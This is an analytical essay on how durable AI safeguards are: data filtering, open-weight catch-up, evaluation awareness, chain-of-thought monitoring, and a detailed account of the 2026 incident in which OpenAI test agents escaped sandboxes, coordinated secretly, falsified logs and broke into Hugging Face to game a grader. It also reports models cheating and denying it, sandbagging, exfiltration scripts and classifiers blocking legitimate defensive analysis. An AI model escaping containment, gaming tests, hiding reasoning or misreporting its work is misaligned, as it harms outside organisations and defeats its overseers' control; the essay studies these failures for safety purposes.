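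The 10,000 steps still took little computing in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think the attacker's main difficulty may be obtaining good text to train on. The relatively harmless documents and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to create, and a truly dangerous collection would probably be harder to put together, though how much harder is unknown.

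Later researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical knowledge as a test case and also actively suppressed it during the initial training. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering reduces unwanted abilities more in larger models, though this evidence covers only models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. It also reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and that those of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Nobody had yet tested how well this protection survives tampering in biological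 models.

Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on biology questions when the prompt included the passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, stopped them from using the passage in this way. But no combination of defences in the study held when the model was both trained further and given the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the text can also read it, so the model adds little. This is fair for a small model that answers multiple-choice questions, but less so for one that can explain a difficult paper to a novice.

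Filtering also seems to work poorly on bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than other models. They suspect that models learn facts from a small set of documents but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost any text. If they are right, removing stories about villains may not prevent emergent misalignment. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, are more hopeful that filtering could reduce such tendencies, but they have not tested this.

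Some knowledge is too useful to leave out of training data. Bengio and colleagues give the example of coding, which customers value highly but which can also be used in cyberattacks. A developer would lose little by removing rare facts about viruses, but few would release a model that cannot program. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but adds that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which ability. In the terms defined earlier, filtering is incomplete rather than brittle, because further training undoes it only slowly, but it doesn't block other routes to harm.

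### The least protected capable model

People who want to misuse AI can choose their model. If one model has the ability they need and no working safeguards, better safeguards on other models will not stop them. On this argument, everyone's safety depends on the least protected capable model, and a closed model's protections matter only until an open model has the same abilities.

Some evidence suggests that misuse moves to the least protected tools. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

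Estimates of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones vary. O'Brien and colleagues, drawing on studies from 2024, put it at six to twelve months. Bengio and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that it was less than a year and shrinking, and AISI cited estimates of four to eight months that December. These figures describe general capability, and the delay for a particular danger could be different. It might be longer in biology if developers of open models filter their data. There is less reason to expect a longer delay for cyberattacks, because the skills they require also make a model good at programming. Defences also take time to build. If open models caught up in six months and DNA manufacturers needed two years (an invented figure) to improve their screening, a perfect filter on the closed model would cover a quarter of the time they needed.

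The usual reply is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, older models and jailbroken closed ones. Wei and colleagues used this reasoning to justify publishing their work. A version of Llama 2 without safety training was already public, so showing how fragile the chat version's refusals were gave attackers little they didn't have. The reply is convincing for a model that is no more capable than existing open models, but much less so for the first open model with a dangerous ability. It can also mislead when people apply it to one release after another, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

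Open weights also have benefits. Bengio and colleagues list access, transparency and reproducible research, and O'Brien and colleagues add that openness spreads power among more people. Safety research benefits too. Wei and colleagues could trace refusals to particular parameters only because Meta had published Llama 2's weights, and they complained that too few well-protected models were public for them to check whether the result held more widely.

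If capable open models are going to exist anyway, some protection has to come from outside the models, which is the case for societal resilience. A company that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous order whichever model the customer consulted, and whether or not that model's safeguards were intact. Other kinds of misuse have no such checkpoint. Someone who makes abusive images with a downloaded model may need only their own computer, and no one else can intervene until the images exist.

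## Testing and monitoring as models become more capable

Attackers, customers who fine-tune a model and people who plant bad data all change the conditions a safeguard works under. Developers also change them when they replace a model with a stronger one, and they can foresee this change because they plan their releases.

Some people argue that a safeguard's success with present models is weak evidence that it will work with later ones. They reason that developers can test a safeguard only on models that exist, and that later models will differ in ways that affect whether it works, such as how easily they recognise a test. According to the HotNews.ro article *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*, a researcher told the news site Axios that many of today's protections could be thrown out once models are clever enough to fool people.

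### When past success is good evidence

Whether a stronger model undermines a safeguard depends on why the safeguard worked. An offline backup survives an attack, however capable the attacker's model is, because nothing connects it to the network. AISI's comparison of models suggested that resistance to jailbreaks also has little to do with capability. But some safeguards rely on a limitation of the model. A behavioural test gives reliable results if the model doesn't realise it is being tested, or doesn't change its behaviour when it does. Reading a model's written reasoning works if the model has to write its plans down. Further training may remove either limitation, even if nobody intends it to.

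The size of the step between models matters too. Suppose a safeguard has held while capability rose by an amount *c*, and that before any testing every possible rate of failure seemed equally likely. The chance that it also holds over a further rise *s* is then

*c* / (*c* + *s*)

If the next model extends the tested range by a tenth, the chance that the safeguard still works is 91%. If it doubles the range, the chance is 50%. Ten small steps that together double the range also give 50%, so gradual progress does not make a safeguard more likely to keep working in the long run. But with small steps, the failure appears in a model only slightly stronger than the last one the safeguard could handle, so the damage is probably limited and the developer can repair the safeguard before going further. After one big jump, the failure appears in a model far more capable than any the developer has managed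 before.

The formula is only an illustration, because capability has no natural unit. Average progress can also look smooth while the one ability a safeguard depends on improves suddenly. Gradual progress helps only if somebody notices when the safeguard fails. If a model behaves well just because it recognises the test, developers may build several generations of models before they find out, and by then many small increases in capability will have added up to a large one.

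### Tests that models recognise

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model that recognises it is being tested can mislead testers. It can underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, which is called sandbagging, or it can appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

On 3 December 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it measures whether its models behave as intended. It said that each generation is better at detecting tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI said stronger models more easily notice made-up data, inconsistent responses from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. A test setting that seems realistic to one generation may seem artificial to the next, even when testers have built it from real conversations.

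Testers have reported very high rates of awareness of being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one AISI test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Figures like this come from different tests of different models, so they don't show a trend. The closest evidence of a trend is a result cited by Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. Across 15 open-weight models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, awareness rose with size as a power law, meaning that each doubling in size multiplied it by about the same factor.

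Realistic tests are hard to build. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

There is good evidence that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They trained two models to follow written rules against covert actions such as lying, withholding information or deliberately underperforming. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. However, covert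 actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, also count such awareness among the things that have already influenced test results.

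A more recent study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, whose work OpenAI cited in December, found the opposite effect. They compared six models' scores on a test of whether they heed warnings with their behaviour in similar real work, using anonymised records from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Infobae reported that the models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks. They heeded the warning in 61.3% of the attempts where they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought they had to resist a prompt injection, which gave them some reason to ignore the warning as an attacker's text.

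Hsu and Arnesen caution that they tested only six models and could match tests with real tasks only approximately. Still, their result suggests that the problem comes more from unclear tests than from cunning models. The result is not entirely reassuring, because scores could improve without any change in how models behave on real tasks. The models heeded warnings in 46.1% of all attempts, and that score might rise to about 61% if later models always guessed a test's purpose correctly.

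A model's awareness of being tested also weakens the evidence from a clean result. If a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 test runs, and every run is a fair sample of real use, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. If the model suspects a test in 96% of the runs, and suspicion always makes it behave well, only 40 runs are informative and the limit rises to about 7%. This estimate is pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing so or acting on it. But testers can also undercount how often models suspect a test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, thought its models might recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers could detect.

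Tests can mislead for other reasons too. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*), so asking the model is a poor check. AISI also found that standard evaluations limit how much computing an agent may use, and that raising the limit changes the agent's measured capability. A tester who sets a low limit can therefore underestimate a model even if it isn't hiding anything.

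Some tests become too easy. Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, took five hours to solve a cyberattack exercise that AISI's experts had spent five months preparing and had hoped to use for several more months. This wastes work but is unlikely to mislead anyone, because everyone can see that the test is outdated. It is more dangerous when a test of good behaviour stops being informative, because the developer was hoping for a perfect score and may not question one.

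OpenAI's response is to combine fixed tests with observation during training and use, and with AI auditors that use a lot of computing power to search for faults. These auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. The searches show that a fault exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. In a post quoted by РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the company said it wants to know how models behave in "far more situations than we can ever test".

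### Reading a model's reasoning

A developer that can't rely on tests can watch the model at work. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Agents produce too much for people to read, so developers typically use one model to check another. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the monitor reviews the agent's actions and the text in which it plans its next ones, and can stop the agent before it causes harm.

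The planning text is valuable because actions are often ambiguous. An agent that deletes a log file may be tidying up or destroying evidence. The planning text may show which, and may do so before the agent deletes the file.

In a 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "fragile opportunity". They argued that present models use this reasoning as working memory for hard problems, so a complicated plan to do harm is likely to leave some trace in the text. But later developments could remove this opportunity. Training that rewards only correct answers could make the text less readable. Training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning could teach it to leave out the revealing parts, and new designs might do most of their reasoning without words.

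Early measurements were fairly encouraging. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities published a benchmark of more than 13,000 tasks that tested whether models could change their written reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. The 13 models had success rates between 0.1% and 15.4%, as Shivam reported in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. A model with so little control over its written reasoning would find it hard to deceive someone who reads that reasoning.

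In its September safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning was markedly less monitorable than before, and Google DeepMind acknowledged a decline for Gemini 4 Argon. AISI measured one likely cause, which is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. 凤凰网 reported that Astra could solve problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, but a nearly sevenfold rise weakens the claim that hard thinking has to appear in writing. It also shows how a jump in one ability can weaken a safeguard that depends on that ability being limited.

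AISI found that recent models also had better control over what they wrote, though they struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The researchers had explicitly told the models to leave things out, and gave no figures for how often models do so unprompted. OpenAI noticed that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor was reading it. This gives the monitor less to read, though the agents may not be concealing anything, since people also write differently for an audience.

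Monitoring still works best on misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or needs a long chain of reasoning. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning. These findings are reassuring about the known cases but are weaker evidence about unknown ones, because investigators would be least likely to find successful concealment.

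OpenAI nevertheless calls Astra the most aligned model available, meaning the one that best does what people intend. *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, asks how the company can measure this and refers to "severe problems with monitorability". The question is fair, because a company can support such a claim by testing the model or watching it at work, and both kinds of evidence have become harder to interpret. In simulations with its cyber filters switched off, Astra also carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

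Monitoring models' written reasoning has become less reliable so far, but it has not failed outright. Calling it brittle means predicting that it will fail suddenly if models learn to do most dangerous planning without writing it down. That change is foreseeable, since Korbak and colleagues described it a year before the measurements began to worsen.

### AISI's forecast and its letter to the prime minister

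AISI made a similar prediction in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight*, a report on how well existing methods of auditing, monitoring and investigating AI would survive as models improved. The report concluded that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many had weakened by December, "some faster than we anticipated". This result is more convincing than a trend picked out afterwards because AISI published its forecast first. But AISI also chose what to measure, so an independent check would be useful.

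AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026 and published the next day, that present safety techniques have "significant limitations". They added that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes their conclusion that, on the current course, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

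Part of their case is that companies now use AI to build AI. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research tasks under human supervision in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directs agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year, and nobody can properly check that much work in one day. Inc. Russia, which summarised the letter, reported that the directors worry companies will hand the checking to other AI systems, and that mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so outsiders may not learn what the models can do until long after the risks begin.

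The directors "remain highly uncertain" about their conclusion and do not know when, or by how much, progress will speed up. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the data came from the developers' own internal estimates. The most quoted sentence describes a lack of reliable evidence that techniques will be adequate, not evidence that they will fail. Given that lack, a company that expects the techniques to work has to give a reason beyond their record so far. AISI plans to propose voluntary standards for monitoring and for automated research.

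Some people inside the companies seem to share the worry. Business Standard, summarising the Axios report, says that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't check their claims, but these sources have seen models that AISI and the public may not have.

### Faults that developers caught

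The strongest objection to this pessimism is that developers do find problems in their most capable models, and sometimes act on them even when this hurts their business. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that internal safety tests had led to the decision. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. So a test can still expose a fault in one of the world's strongest models, with or without evaluation awareness, and a company under commercial pressure can respond by giving up a launch.

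The episode does not show how many faults the tests missed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company had removed the fault or only stopped it from appearing in tests. Shelving a model protects the public, but if a company keeps using it for research, the company's own computers and anything connected to them remain exposed.

In another OpenAI case, evaluations before internal use missed some unwanted behaviour in a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff noticed it during limited, monitored use, according to a company statement quoted by thezvi in *openai shares some alignment problems*. For a model like this, monitored use may be the only realistic way to find certain faults, because a short test doesn't give them time to appear. It also exposes the company to those faults before it knows what they are.

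Anthropic has also accepted delays for the sake of caution. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after finding unwanted behaviour. HotNews.ro reported that a later internal review found problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including opportunities to cheat, so the first discovery had missed many of the problems. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the next stage of its latest model to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

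More capable models may also help to repair safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers, AI agents that carry out alignment research, had mitigated ten target failures. If such work becomes easy, developers could fix faults about as quickly as new models produce them. A safeguard's past success would then matter less, because each generation of models could have its own repairs. But somebody had already identified the target failures, so the result is little evidence about faults that no test or monitor has found. It is also unclear from the word "mitigated" how much of each failure remained. Developers also need tests to judge whether a repair worked, and a later model may recognise that it is being tested.

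## The 2026 agent incidents: failed safeguards or missing ones

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic had found the faults described so far themselves, but Hugging Face noticed this one first. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. Many people called the breach a warning shot, but it is less clear that it shows safeguards are brittle, because OpenAI had switched several of them off for the test.

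### The Hugging Face breach

Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI for the METR report.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can attack software. Each exercise specifies a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some exercises are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow an attack. ExploitGym's makers put the share of these at 30–40%, according to METR. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%). These 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents later discussed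 with each other.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access. But the agents fetched software packages from a shared server, and on 8 July some began leaving messages for each other there. About 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the server and reached the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public can use.

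The agents were trying to pass the test. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed an automated grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how this grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a grader, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

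The attack began on 11 July. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours by then quickly took part, and about 700 agents took part in all. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on a total of 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

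At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process probably ended them, but doesn't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the attack three days later.

OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 19 July, an alert had led its staff to a separate attack by other agents on OpenAI's research systems. While cleaning up, they found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that Hugging Face had already done so in response to the attack on it. OpenAI therefore made the connection partly by luck, while dealing with a different attack.

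Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the package server down completely. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

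### Which protections were working

| Protection | State during the tests | What happened, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for cyberattacks | Off, so that OpenAI could measure the models' full ability | OpenAI says they would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe |
| Standard instructions to stay within bounds | Replaced by lighter ones | In later trials, the standard set-up could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems more than 100-fold |
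| Automatic review of risky actions | Off | In later trials, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Aimed mainly at internal coding, not research runs | OpenAI says its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| Sandbox and network controls | On | Agents reached the internet |
| Security alerts | On | They led staff to the agents' activity on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |

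The sandbox was brittle, as the early July repair shows. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but two days later the agents had found another way through. The repair blocked only the routes OpenAI knew about. OpenAI could have foreseen that there would be a new one, because agents had just spent weeks finding the others.

OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers because a classifier that blocks cyberattacks would also have blocked the exercises. If one had prevented the breach, it would have done so largely by stopping the test from running. This reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can be done without changing the test's result.

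A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would probably have worked, because they wrote openly about cheating, even while they were researching ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small trials, and the reasoning it saw was about fooling the automated grader rather than people. A monitor that read only the recorded actions might have missed some of this. Still, the table's figures for protections that were off come from trials OpenAI ran after the event, and it is easier to build a monitor that catches an attack once you have read the attackers' notes. OpenAI calls the figures preliminary in places, and METR had no mandate to check them.

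The human response was weak rather than brittle. The alarm on 27 June worked, and the people who responded correctly identified the source. A better sandbox would not have helped the leaders responsible for incidents understand the significance of the message board, which OpenAI says they had not grasped when tests resumed.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, and it is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. It now also monitors its leading models' reasoning during training and testing. It removed the package server from the research environment, required stronger sandboxes and added a second, separate layer of network controls. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July. The training pauses that followed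 were a separate decision.

The damage was limited in ways that nobody would plan to rely on. The victim's own protection did the most. Hugging Face ended the intrusion, though the unexplained shutdown had already removed most of the attackers. The agents' narrow aim may also have helped, since at least one important coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face's systems when they turned out to be unconnected to the test.

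### Safeguards that got in the defenders' way

Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The account is second-hand, but METR's experience makes it believable. Its investigators also ran into cyber classifiers when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, until OpenAI gave them a version without those classifiers, which they called crucial for their work.

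The magazine's further claim that GLM 5.2 contained the agents "where humans could not" is harder to accept. According to METR's timeline, most of the agents stopped for an unknown reason and Hugging Face cut off the rest. The timeline does not mention another model containing them.

If the first part is right, the attackers worked without classifiers while the people investigating them had to work around them. This is the over-refusal problem with higher stakes. Instructions for an attack and an analysis of that attack contain much of the same material, so they are hard to tell apart with a filter that checks only content. METR's case suggests giving known defenders access to a less restricted model. That helps only if access is arranged beforehand, because a company under attack can't wait days for approval. The need to avoid such delays also favours open weights, which Hugging Face could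 use without asking anyone.

### The smaller incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, and a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The missing layer was containment, since a misconfigured sandbox may not confine a model at all. The breaches are therefore poor evidence about whether a correctly configured sandbox would have contained the models, but better evidence that relying on a single sandbox is dangerous.

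AISI's report on 122 runs of its own cyber tests also describes unsanctioned behaviour by agents. The classifiers were off in these runs, as they were at OpenAI, so the incident isn't evidence against them. METR cites it as one sign that other companies' agents had improvised message boards too, which makes the behaviour look less like a quirk of one OpenAI research model.

More OpenAI cases came out in the autumn. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them and no email was sent, but the article does not report that any outside control stopped it. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injections. If so, a safeguard caused the fault, and checking that the safeguard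 was switched on would not have revealed the problem.

### Three readings

Some researchers see the breach mainly as an alignment failure and expect such failures to get worse as models improve. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, compared it with incidents from six months earlier and wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hindustan Times, warned that similar losses of control could easily happen in financial markets.

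The best support for this reading comes from the model's training. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both increased over the training runs behind the research model. Training had sometimes rewarded the model for this behaviour. Agents that found each other's notes learned to collaborate through them, and over one run the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

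OpenAI also called the breach an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, but this combination may be less rare than the company suggests. OpenAI explains that large-scale training will always include some broken tasks, and it wants models that keep going for a long time. It also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

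It is less certain whether capability itself makes things worse. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet nearly all the attackers were copies of it. This might mean that the training for persistence and collaboration mattered more than general ability, in which case a developer can do something about it. Or OpenAI may have run many more copies of the research model. OpenAI withheld some of the figures on the scale of the tests, so outsiders can't compare the rates. AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra suggest that capability does make things worse, but a comparison with only two earlier models is weak evidence of a trend.

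Security specialists tend to blame ordinary negligence. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and to warnings that staff missed. On this view, the July incident happened because a company gave software designed to attack computers a shared server with a route to the outside, saw the software misuse it, and carried on.

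Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, add that words like "rogue" draw attention away from management. They worry that official investigations focused on the models' behaviour will end up building the company's defence for it. They have a point, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards", which is accurate but leaves out who reduced them. Responsibility is a separate question from cause, though, and OpenAI can be fully to blame for the breach even if no company yet knows how to train such a model reliably.

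The speed of the second escape is harder to explain by negligence. After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI did what a competent security team would normally do. It took the server down, removed the shared password, blocked the vulnerable paths and told the manufacturer. These steps prevented another escape for about two days. A careful company would probably have cut every connection before letting the agents run again. But a model that can't fetch software or look anything up is much less useful, so companies will keep wanting to reopen some connections.

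Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the two. They are computer scientists known for arguing that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions, and say known methods would have prevented the breach. But they consider securing agents an unsolved problem that takes more than applying 30-year-old techniques, and they think it will stay manageable only if companies and governments invest in it as agents improve. They expect an extra dollar to achieve more if it is spent on controlling agents from outside than on alignment.

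They also admit that their earlier work paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions", and had underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in an area such as cyberattack. The admission about precautions matters most here, because an argument that existing methods are good enough depends on people using them. OpenAI, with more expertise and money than almost any other developer, had not used several of its own.

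Their reading fits the July evidence best. The missing layers, especially the monitor, support the claim about known methods, and the second escape supports the claim that the problem is unsolved. The reading is weaker as a forecast. The monitor would have worked in July because the agents explained their plans in plain language, but OpenAI reported in September that Astra was harder to monitor in this way. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that since the summer companies have moved quickly to lock agents in, but have been slower to improve their ability to detect a loss of control. If Verma is right, companies have repaired containment, the layer that failed most visibly, and the next failure may be harder to notice.

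### What a few disclosed cases can establish

Since July, it has been clear that agents can coordinate without permission and that a sandbox at a leading company can fail. One case is enough to show that something is possible, but these cases are much weaker evidence of how often agents behave this way.

An exact rate can't be calculated because METR gives the number of agents launched only as tens of thousands. If it was 20,000, 6% of them used the message board, and if it was 50,000, 2.4% did. Even an exact rate would be hard to interpret, because the agents influenced one another. Seven hundred agents that joined an attack after reading the same messages are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. A rate for the industry would also require the number of test runs at every company in which nothing went wrong, which nobody has published.

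The publicly known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part quiet once it knew. When an agent does something similar inside a company's own network, there is no outside victim to report it. NPR reported that independent researchers had found further incidents and said OpenAI had known about them but not disclosed them. In September OpenAI disclosed six more and announced a system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. A rise in reported incidents since then may therefore reflect better reporting as much as worse behaviour.

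Even the best-documented case has gaps. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked for a review of events only between 7 and 13 July. METR says the formal period started on 26 June, but nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. METR's remit did not cover the behaviour in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the effectiveness of the safeguards. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where it notes otherwise. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR acknowledges that the model made mistakes and says it could not rule out that some were deliberate.

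On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash. According to The Decoder, METR says a full inquiry would need to cover, among other things, whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned repairs address the cause. METR thinks such an inquiry could take weeks or months. The three readings differ on those two questions, and for now the public has only OpenAI's answers.

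## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

OpenAI and at least 11 other AI companies had published safety frameworks when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Critics say the commitments in these frameworks are brittle because a company keeps them only until they become a burden. Companies can expect that burden to grow, since safety work uses time and computing power that a competitor can spend on its next model.

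Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies, which still appears to be the latest published count. The number had more than doubled during 2025.

### From a threshold to a decision

In a framework, a company usually names a dangerous capability, describes how it will test for it, and lists the safeguards a model with that capability needs. Someone at the company then decides whether to go ahead, wait or stop. OpenAI went through all these steps with its model Astra in about a month.

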